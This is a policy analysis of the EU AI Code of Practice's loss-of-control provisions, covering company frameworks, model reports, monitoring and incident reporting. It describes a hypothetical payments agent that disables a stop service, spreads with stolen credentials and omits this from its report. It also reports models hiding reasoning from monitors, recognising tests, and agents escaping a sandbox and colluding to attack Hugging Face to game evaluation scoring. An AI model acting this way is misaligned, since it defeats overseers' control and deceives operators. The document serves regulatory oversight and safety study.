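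Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall came from companies not using practices that others already had. Existing practices would have helped less with risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, where such a company would have scored only 39%.

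Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues called mitigations for loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" because companies typically described open research questions instead of measures they would take. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a release.

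The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice than it promises. The researchers also judged whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their criteria differ from the Code's, so a low score doesn't prove that a signatory fails to comply. But a threshold without measurable conditions would be hard to reconcile with Measure 4.1, which requires measurable tiers.

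### xAI's honesty threshold

In its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework*, xAI (2025) set an unusually concrete criterion for loss of control. xAI would deploy a system only if the system's dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark was below 50%. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. xAI chose this measure because it regarded deception as one of the propensities that could increase the risk of losing control.

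The criterion was measurable but lenient, since a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass. Lying under pressure is also only loosely related to whether people can direct, modify or shut down a model. Because the criterion measured a propensity but no capability, it would not have been enough to define a risk tier under Measure 4.1.

xAI then reported a dishonesty rate above the limit for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. One could defend such an exception on the grounds that people use a coding model to write programs, not as a general source of answers. The published criterion contained no exception for coding models, however, and honesty matters in coding too. In the payments scenario, the agent's report omits that it disabled the stop service, and this omission helps the failure to go unnoticed for weeks.

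The company's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of June 2026 is closer to the Code. xAI (2026) now uses the Code's definition of loss of control and promises to review risk tiers, add safety margins and proceed only if the risks are acceptable. But the framework's passages on loss of control refer to a set of benchmarks, simulated deployments in sandboxes and monitoring after release, and no longer name MASK or give any numerical limit. Under the framework, the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

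The new approach could be better, because a single honesty score is a poor measure of the risk. xAI may also have given the AI Office more precise tiers than it has published. But outsiders can no longer check results against the company's limit. In 2025, anyone could see that the result for Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded that limit, whereas the 2026 text gives no figure to compare results with.

In the versions of their frameworks in force in 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead used capabilities as triggers, which fits Measure 4.1. Anthropic's trigger was a model's ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. If a model could do this, Anthropic had to make the case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind's levels depended on whether a model was stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that the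 company could no longer rule out the model undermining human control. Neither framework specified how rarely a model would have to misbehave once it met the trigger.

### OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, although its own tests had shown that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A release decision like this can depend heavily on a judgement about the model's propensities.

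OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by capability. Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It reached "High" for biology and chemistry and stayed below "High" for AI self-improvement. Two of these three categories cover parts of loss of control, which has no separate category in these results. Self-improvement is one of the sources of risk that the Code names, and OpenAI's cybersecurity assessment covers attacks that the model starts on its own.

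The monitoring tests were discouraging. When researchers told Astra to write its reasoning in a particular way, it complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In another test, they instructed Astra to attack a planted target. A monitor that read only its chain of thought caught every successful attack until the researchers told Astra about the monitor. Astra then wrote less reasoning, although nobody had told it to hide anything, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Behaviour like this raises the payments estimate from 0.2 to 1.6. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack.

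OpenAI said it was confident in releasing Astra because the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published on the same day, calls alignment "the primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection. The table shows some of the evidence. Its first three rows give results at the highest reasoning effort, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

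| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious misalignment flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

OpenAI created the tests in the first two rows after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have learned them in advance. This makes the improvement more convincing.

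The last row is harder to interpret because OpenAI judged misalignment in those tasks from the model's chain of thought, and its other tests had shown that Astra's chain of thought reveals less. This could partly explain why Astra received fewer flags, in which case the lower count overstates how much its behaviour improved.

Outside evaluators were also more cautious. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version, and 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort contained a statement by the model that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it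 out more explicitly. In the institute's comparison of eight models, Astra also attempted such attacks far more often than Sol, a difference that OpenAI's own tests gave no reason to expect.

The Code allows a provider to rely on alignment, since Measure 5.1 includes changing a model's behaviour among its mitigations. But under Appendix 3.3, the more a provider's decision depends on a mitigation, the more thoroughly the provider has to test it. A provider that relies mainly on alignment therefore needs its strongest evidence for alignment, and evaluation awareness makes that evidence particularly hard to obtain.

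In the payments estimate, the risk stays the same if a new version makes half as many attempts but each is twice as likely to go undetected. OpenAI's simulation suggests that serious misbehaviour fell by about half. How much the undetected share rises depends heavily on the monitor, as the attacks on the planted target showed.

OpenAI also extended its misalignment monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. The system reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation. It runs while the agent acts instead of checking each action in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes. For some API requests, it can send an alert but can't stop the agent.

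OpenAI has said that it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. Such a limit could become part of a risk tier, since Measure 4.1 allows other suitable metrics alongside capabilities. Tiers must be measurable, so OpenAI would have to state how much of a model's misbehaviour its monitors must be able to catch.

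## What the provider must report to the AI Office

The provider of the payments agent has tested its model, estimated the risk and decided to release the model. Under Commitment 7 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, it must explain all of this to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The provider does not need the AI Office's approval before release, so officials may discover a weak argument in the report only after the agent is running in customers' systems.

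The provider may refer to documents the AI Office already has. It may cover several models in one report if its work on one model cannot be understood without the others. Smaller companies may give less detail.

### A checklist for loss of control

The first two columns of the table come from the Code. The last two give invented examples for the payments agent.

| Measure | What the provider must supply | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
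|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | A description of the model's propensities and how they differ from those of its other models | How often the agent disables stop services, copies itself or hides its actions, next to the previous model's rates | A statement that the agent is "well aligned" |
| 7.1 | A specification of how the model should behave, with the system prompt | A rule that the agent must never disable a stop service to finish a job | A rule that the agent should be safe and helpful |
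| 7.2 | A detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the safety margin | An estimate that allows for recognised tests and selective misbehaviour | A thousand clean runs, with no word on whether the agent recognised them as tests |
| 7.2 | The foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail | A numerical limit on attempts to disable a control | "Significant new information" |
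| 7.3 | All evaluation results relevant to the risk | Every relevant test, good or bad, for each version and setting | The three tests with the best results |
| 7.3 | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | Complete runs, with the agent's reasoning and every command | The agent's closing messages |
| 7.3 | The safety mitigations and their limitations | How often the monitor misses an agent that is trying to avoid it | A list of the mitigations |
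| 7.3 | How future models may differ in capabilities and propensities | A warning that the next version may ask for permission less often, with a plan to test this | A promise that the next version will be safer |
| 7.4 | Available reports from independent external evaluators | A full report on several weeks of testing, including the evaluators' doubts | One favourable sentence about a three-day test |

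Measure 7.1 requires only a "high-level" description of propensities, which could be a single paragraph. Officials can check it against the evaluation results, which Measure 7.3 requires in much more detail. For each evaluation, the provider explains the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compares scores across model versions and test settings. For the payments agent, these comparisons would show whether harmful acts become more common as a deadline approaches, and whether the agent still behaves well without the safety training.

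If a report omits how the testers elicited the behaviour, an official can't tell whether a low rate of harmful acts came from a thorough test or a superficial one. The Future of Life Institute noted that one company listed its elicitation techniques without specifying which evaluations used them.

The five samples must be random, which stops a provider from picking flattering runs, but five can easily miss rare behavior. If the agent disables the stop service in 10% of test runs, five samples have a 41% chance of including an example. If it does so in 1% of runs, the chance is about 5%, and the AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. Five samples are more useful for checking the quality of a test, such as whether the scenario was realistic and the scoring was sensible. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples. The provider must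 also include any run that materially informs the understanding of the risk, so it can't leave out the one run in a thousand in which the agent disabled the stop service.

### Why the intended behaviour matters

When the payments agent disables the stop service, its provider could call this a failure or an overeager attempt to follow the employee's instruction to finish on time. To decide which it was, an official needs to know what the provider wanted the agent to do. Measure 7.1 therefore requires the provider to set out the principles the model should follow, how it should rank different principles and instructions, and which topics it should refuse. The provider must also include the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions the model receives before a user writes anything.

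A specification gives the provider a baseline for spotting problematic behaviour, according to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model began to flatter users, which conflicted with its intended behaviour.

The Code does not state how detailed a specification must be. Chan concludes that the specification must cover all intended behaviour that could significantly affect systemic risk, including limits on a model's autonomy. An earlier version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models contained no principles on autonomy. Officials can look for such omissions by comparing the specification with the provider's advertising and choice of tests. For example, a company that advertises an agent's ability to work alone for hours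 presumably has a view on what the agent may do in that time.

Ranking every possible conflict would be impractical. OpenAI's specification contains more than 30 principles, and even 30 form 435 pairs. Chan therefore reads the Code as covering only the conflicts that could significantly affect systemic risk. For the payments agent, one such conflict is between an employee's request for speed and the stop service. Another is between the employee's instructions and text that an attacker may have planted in a file the agent reads.

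A model can have several system prompts, because a provider may give it different instructions in a chat app and in its interface for developers. Chan argues that the provider must supply the prompts for all its own products that use the model. In March 2026, xAI published its prompts for Grok 4 and Anthropic published those for its web and mobile apps, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind published none. The Code requires providers to give the prompts to the AI Office, not to the public, so not publishing them doesn't show that OpenAI or Google DeepMind broke its commitment.

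Customers' own prompts probably fall outside the requirement. The payments company could tell the agent to finish overnight jobs no matter what, and the provider would not know. Measure 7.3 partly covers this by requiring the provider to explain its assumptions about how customers will use the model and integrate it into their own systems.

A specification is more useful for judging whether a model is misaligned with the provider's intent than with human values. If the provider allowed the agent to bypass controls for urgent jobs, the agent could disable the stop service during one without violating its specification, but the company would still be unable to shut the agent down. Officials therefore have to assess the specification before using it to assess the model.

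### The justification and what would defeat it

Measure 7.2 requires the provider to justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable and to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The provider must also explain how it made the decision and whether outsiders, including external evaluators, influenced it.

In the payments estimate, if the agent finds credentials in 6% of attempts, the pessimistic case is 0.48 severe events a year, just below the provider's limit of 0.5. The justification would therefore fail if attempts rose from 10 to 11 a year, or if a customer stored credentials less securely and the agent found them in 7% of attempts.

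The conditions also affect the duty to update the report, because the first example of a ground for an update is the occurrence of one of these conditions. If the provider writes only that its justification depends on "no significant new information", neither its staff nor the AI Office can easily tell when such information has appeared.

### External reports and future models

The provider must give the AI Office any available reports from its external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators keep control over publication, and including a report does not mean the provider endorses its conclusions. The provider must also explain why it chose its evaluators, or why it was entitled to proceed without any. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on the AI Office's workshop about evaluators'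 qualifications and independence. It should make those explanations easier to assess.

The Model Report also describes the access, time and other resources that evaluators had. These details matter because a short test, such as Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra, can produce the same favourable result as a long one.

Under Measure 7.3, the provider describes in general terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models, and how future models may differ in capabilities and propensities. Changes in propensities are hard to forecast. A provider that plans to reward the payments agent for finishing more jobs can't predict how often the new version will disable the stop service, but it can name this as a danger and commit to repeating the relevant tests. The AI Office treats such plans as subject to change.

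Measure 7.5 covers developments that change the wider risk, such as a model whose chain of thought has become harder for people to read. GPT-6 Astra is a likely example.

### Deadlines and updates

The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the provider places the model on the market. The provider may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the provider sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification and any changes to the wider risk, but it need not include the description of propensities, the specification or the evaluation results. The AI Office could therefore have the provider's argument without most of the evidence for about three weeks, during which the payments company alone would run the agent about 575,000 times.

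After release, the provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. Apart from the conditions the provider listed itself, the Code's examples are:

- a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, for instance through further training or new tools;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into AI systems;
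- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- new evidence that the assessment was materially inaccurate or that its tests are a poor guide to behaviour outside them.

The third example includes similar models, so a company may have to reconsider its report after an incident involving another company's model. The fourth example could apply if researchers found that the payments agent recognised most of its provider's tests.

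The deadline for updating the report depends on why the update is needed. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must complete a new assessment and update the report before it releases the change. If it discovers a problem in a model already on the market, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do both. Once it has approved an update internally, it normally has five business days to give the AI Office access to the updated report.

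For its most capable models, the provider also updates the report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* words the first of these exemptions more broadly. It treats a six-monthly update as unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, and does not mention propensities or affordances. OpenAI would therefore not need to make a six-monthly update for a payments agent that had become much more likely to disable the stop service but no more capable. OpenAI separately promises to update a report when the basis for accepting the risk has materially weakened, which should cover a change that serious. But its staff would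 first have to notice the change, which a regular review of propensities would make more likely.

### What officials and the public can see

The AI Office receives the full Model Report. The provider may redact only what national security laws require. Those laws could include the laws of a non-EU country that apply to the provider. EU confidentiality rules protect the information once officials have it.

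Under Measure 10.1, the provider keeps further material on file in case the AI Office asks for it. This includes detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations, which the provider must retain for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. The provider also keeps track of its key decisions and its reasons for relying on particular methods.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Measure 10.2 requires the provider to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary includes high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the mitigations, but the provider can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective. The provider does not have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe or safer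 than an earlier one.

### What companies have published

Several signatories publish safety documents on individual models, but organize them around their own policies. OpenAI links its documents to the Code most clearly. It describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires, and says that it records each model's results in a Model Report and publishes details in system cards or similar documents. Anthropic (2026) publishes short summaries headed "Model Report" on its *Transparency Hub*, with links to longer system cards. Their risk sections follow Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, not the Code's list of risks.

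On loss of control, OpenAI provides a clearer scale and Anthropic a clearer verdict. OpenAI's framework has three tiers:

1. The model completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations.
2. The model performs roughly as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including monitoring of its chain of thought.
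3. The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

The tiers describe what a model can do, as Measure 4.1 requires. OpenAI calls them exploratory, except for the part on AI self-improvement. The published results for GPT-6 Astra use the Preparedness Framework's categories instead, so outsiders have to work out the loss-of-control tier. The monitoring tests don't settle whether Astra belongs in the second tier, because it could often evade a monitor that read only its reasoning, but not one that also saw its actions.

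Anthropic's summaries instead give an overall estimate of "alignment risk", the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend. In August 2026 Anthropic raised this estimate from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. It judges the risk of catastrophic harm from such behaviour to be low for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, but the summaries give no figure or threshold for "low".

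Anthropic reports some of the evidence. It tested whether each model could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor catching it. The models almost never succeeded when the monitor could read their reasoning. On one test with the reasoning hidden, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic explains that Haiku 5.5 often declined to try and that the monitor caught most of its attempts. A reader would learn more from separate figures for how often the model declined, which reflects its propensities, and how often it was caught when it tried, which reflects its capabilities.

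The summaries also show why a provider can't infer a model's propensities from its capabilities. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 does not reach the higher thresholds for weapons and autonomy because it is no more capable than the company's most advanced models. It assessed alignment risk separately, noting that a less capable model can still pose this kind of risk. On MASK, the test of honesty under pressure, Sonnet 5.5 did better than the more capable Opus 5.5 but worse than its predecessor, Sonnet 5. Measure 7.1 requires a provider to describe this kind of difference between models.

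Google has published less definite criteria. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls the company's approach to misalignment exploratory. The *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 set capability levels for misalignment "for illustration only" and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Readers could see what Google had tested but not which result would have stopped a release. Google has since merged misalignment with the risks of automated AI research, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the updated document. All three companies may have given the AI Office more detail than they have published.

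### Who decides what counts as a good justification

The Code requires providers to justify their decisions but lets them decide what counts as an adequate justification. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that this hides value judgements inside apparently technical work. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done what it declined to do. The choice is defensible and OpenAI disclosed it, but it reflects a judgement that overestimating a capability is better than missing one.

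The payments provider faces the same kind of choice if the agent asks an employee whether it may disable the stop service. The provider could count the run as safe because the agent asked first, or as a warning because the agent considered disabling the service at all. The harmful-act rate depends on this choice, but an official who sees only the rate would not know that the provider had made one.

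Martino Lena gives two further examples. One is OpenAI's decision to release Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor. Better science could help measure this loss of monitorability more precisely, but would not settle how much is acceptable. The other is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Both companies may have acted in good faith, but Martino Lena thinks regulators should not have to rely on that.

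The proposed remedy is a public taxonomy, maintained by the AI Office, of the points in a model's development and use where providers cannot avoid such judgements. Providers would place each decision in the taxonomy and state the principles behind it. The AI Office could compare companies, identify outliers and challenge their choices, but it would not prescribe the answers. Martino Lena wants the next revision of the Code to introduce the taxonomy, and notes that a first version could draw on documents that are already public.

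The Code's recitals give two reasons for leaving providers so much freedom. Recital (f) calls finding the most effective safety methods "an evolving challenge" and encourages providers to develop better ones. A fixed template written in July 2025 might have had no place for the results on whether models recognise tests, which are now so important. Recital (c) says the detail in documentation should be proportionate to the risk. Anthropic's statement on the Code similarly called for public visibility into safety practices "while preserving private sector agility".

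Recital (f) is a good argument against prescribing methods, but a weak one against the taxonomy, which would leave the methods open. Recital (c) is a stronger objection, because a provider makes hundreds of small choices in a single evaluation. The AI Office could limit the reporting burden by asking only about choices that might change the decision to release. For the payments agent, the provider would have to explain how it counted requests to disable the stop service if counting them the other way would push the rate over its limit.

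The Code also gives the AI Office more access than the criticism suggests, since officials can already ask for a provider's key decisions and its reasons for choosing a method. But they have to know what to ask for, and each company records its decisions differently. A taxonomy would help most by making companies easier to compare and by letting the public see choices that are now unpublished. Providers could still give the same bland reason for every choice, so officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a poor reason.

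## Monitoring, incident reports and enforcement

A Model Report describes what the provider knew when it released the payments agent. Customers then run the agent millions of times, in conditions that no test fully reproduced. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* therefore requires the provider to keep monitoring the model and to report serious incidents to the AI Office. These duties were first seriously tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

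### Monitoring after release

Under Measure 3.5, the provider gathers information about the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" to check whether the risk is still acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The Code's example methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and analysis of the model's inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. The Code also lists monitoring what outsiders can't see, such as hidden chains of thought, which is especially useful for learning about propensities.

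If the provider sells its own product built on the model, it must also monitor the model in that product. The payments agent is harder to monitor because it runs inside a customer's systems. The provider might see the command that disabled the stop service without knowing that staff had not approved it. It would probably need an agreement with the payments company to share records of such events.

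Real use can supply evidence that would be expensive to get from tests. Three million runs without a harmful act would put the upper bound on the rate of such acts at about one in a million, and the payments company produces that many runs in about 16 weeks. Suppose a change to the model raised the rate of attempts to disable the stop service from one to ten per million runs. The company would then see about two attempts a week instead of one every five weeks, and should be able to see the difference in its records within a month or two.

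That assumes someone notices the attempts. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the Centre for European Policy, that reading chains of thought offers little practical protection, because spotting misbehaviour in one record is much easier than raising useful alerts across millions. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the payments agent's runs, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a year (27 a day), and staff would have to find ten real attempts among them.

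### Free access for outside evaluators

The provider must also give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the model after release. For each systemic risk, they get:

- the most capable version on the market;
- its chains of thought, if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, with its chains of thought if available.

The provider publishes its criteria for selecting evaluators and may use stricter criteria for the less protected version. It can provide access remotely, on its own premises or on hardware it supplies.

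Measure 3.5 protects the evaluators' independence. The provider may not train its models on their tests without permission, which also makes the next model less likely to recognise those tests. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as not misusing customers' data. Its disclosure procedure normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after the provider learns of the findings. An evaluator who found that the payments agent disables stop services could publish the result even if the provider disagreed.

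The Code doesn't define an adequate number of evaluators, so a provider could appoint very few. But outsiders with continuing access could test for problems nobody had thought of before release, which a three-day test rarely allows.

### Which incidents to report, and when

Under Commitment 9, signatories track, document and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

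| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

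The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, and only exceptional circumstances excuse a late one. The five-day deadline applies when a model copies its own weights out of secure storage, because the Code's wording covers "(self-)exfiltration" as well as theft by people.

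The payments scenario is harder to classify. Payment systems probably count as critical infrastructure, but staff restored them after two days, so the disruption was arguably not irreversible. The agent also did not exfiltrate its weights, because its copies were new processes on the company's machines and the model they used stayed with the provider. However, it used administrator credentials without permission to spread through the company's systems. That could well be a serious cybersecurity breach, so a cautious provider would report it within five days.

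Those five days could start weeks after the first harmful act, because the payments company has to notice the failure, trace it to the agent and inform the provider. To shorten this delay, Measure 9.1 requires providers to make it easy for customers and others to report incidents, and to search media reports, research papers and incident databases for them.

A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. If staff had caught the agent's copies before any payment failed, that event alone would not have required the provider to file a report. Near misses still count in the risk assessment and the Model Report, and a later incident report must include any connected pattern of near misses found through monitoring.

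### Explaining the cause

The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the provider has done about it. The root-cause analysis can follow later, so the AI Office may receive the first report within days but wait months for an explanation of the cause. The provider updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

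The analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. For the payments agent, this means the command that disabled the stop service, the employee's request to finish on time, and the reason the reviewing agent approved the work.

If a provider ended its analysis at the file in which the agent found the administrator credentials, it would explain how the agent was able to spread, but not why it disabled the stop service. This passage of the Code doesn't mention propensities, but a tendency to put speed before instructions would clearly be a factor that contributed to the output. Replaying the run with a different deadline, or with an explicit ban on touching the stop service, would help show whether the agent has that tendency.

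A recital adds that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also warns that information can be lost before anyone recognises an incident, so providers need to keep records in advance.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to the police but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

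OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in a sandbox. Stan (2026) explains in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then attacked the systems that run Hugging Face's service. The agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

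Stan's article, written a week after OpenAI's announcement, described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test. The nonprofit METR investigated independently and published a more detailed account in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

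How to prevent a repeat depends on why the agents attacked. If they had done so mainly to get the answers, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by storing the answers elsewhere. But agents that attack other companies to find out how a test scores them may have a broader tendency to pursue high scores by any means they can find, which could also show up in tests with no answer key. In the Code's terms, this tendency is misalignment with human intent. The message board also makes "colluding" a better description of these agents than of those in Vaid's experiments, which merely copied one another's cheating.

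The Code does not require an investigation like METR's. Kara (2026), in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, points out that the EU does not require independent investigations of incidents or routine sharing of lessons between developers. The investigations of the Hugging Face incident were voluntary, and their limited scope left important questions unanswered. Kara recommends requiring independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, specifying which records developers must keep, and making it easier to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face did not know for five days whose agents had attacked it, which is a good argument for making agents easier to trace.

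### When the AI Office learned of it

Accounts differ on how the EU found out about the break-in. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post", Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. But according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public.

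The evidence favours the Commission on the main point. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the break-in, and Kara also says that the company notified EU authorities. The official's statement is the only evidence of when it did so. Since Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July, "before they become public" most plausibly means before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. Benifei could still have been right about how most people in Brussels found out, because a private notice to the AI Office does not inform members of the Parliament.

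Whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline depends on when it realised that its models were involved. If it learned this only from Hugging Face's disclosure, a report by 21 July would have been on time. If its own staff noticed before then, the deadline would have been earlier.

### Why the next incident might not be reportable

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the break-in, but that future incidents may escape the duty. Two features of this incident made it easier to bring within the rules. Herbosch sits on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office.

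In OpenAI's test, the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, pointed out that Sol was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI therefore already had duties under the AI Act for that model, including incident reporting. If it had tested only the unreleased model, it could have argued that the Act did not yet apply.

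Küsters disagrees about the incident itself, arguing that it probably fell outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. That argument is stronger for the unreleased model than for Sol. OpenAI might reply that the tested version of Sol was not the one it sold, but the Code's glossary generally treats versions with fewer safeguards as the same model for risk assessment.

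The other feature was the severity of the attack. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlike the Code, it does not list cyberattacks separately. A provider that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that a break-in without lasting damage is not serious enough to report.

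In May 2026, OpenAI's agents interacted with RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers later said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had not filed an incident report. OpenAI also did not report an incident in which its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly, and noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to qualify.

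If the researchers were right about RubyGems, the agents had tried to attack an outside organisation two months before the Hugging Face break-in. An early report might have led OpenAI or the AI Office to look for the same tendency in other tests. This is the best argument for Kara's proposal to make near misses reportable. But a developer that runs thousands of agents could produce many trivial near misses, so the rule would need its own threshold.

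According to Kara, California officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, even though a California company had caused it.

### Models used only inside a company

A model can cause harm before any customer has access to it. The developer's staff may use it for months to write code or run experiments, often giving it broad access to internal systems. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have reported that models reached real organisations' systems during tests.

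Several of the Code's provisions apply before release. A recital commits signatories to managing systemic risk throughout a model's life, including its development. Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests at suitable points, for example when training has used a certain amount of computing power or when more people get access to the model. The rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks and the duty to protect against sabotage by the model also apply inside the company.

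However, a payments agent that never reached the market would face only these lighter tests, without the full assessment, the required external evaluators or a Model Report. Such tests could easily miss a tendency that appears in one run in a million.

It is also disputed whether the Act covers such models. If it does not, the AI Office may have no power to enforce the Code's commitments on development.

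The case against applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models rests mainly on the text of the Act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model likewise leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, as saying that applying the powers to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". Gori described the Act as product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market".

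The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The Act partly supports this. Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses of ordinary models, but models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

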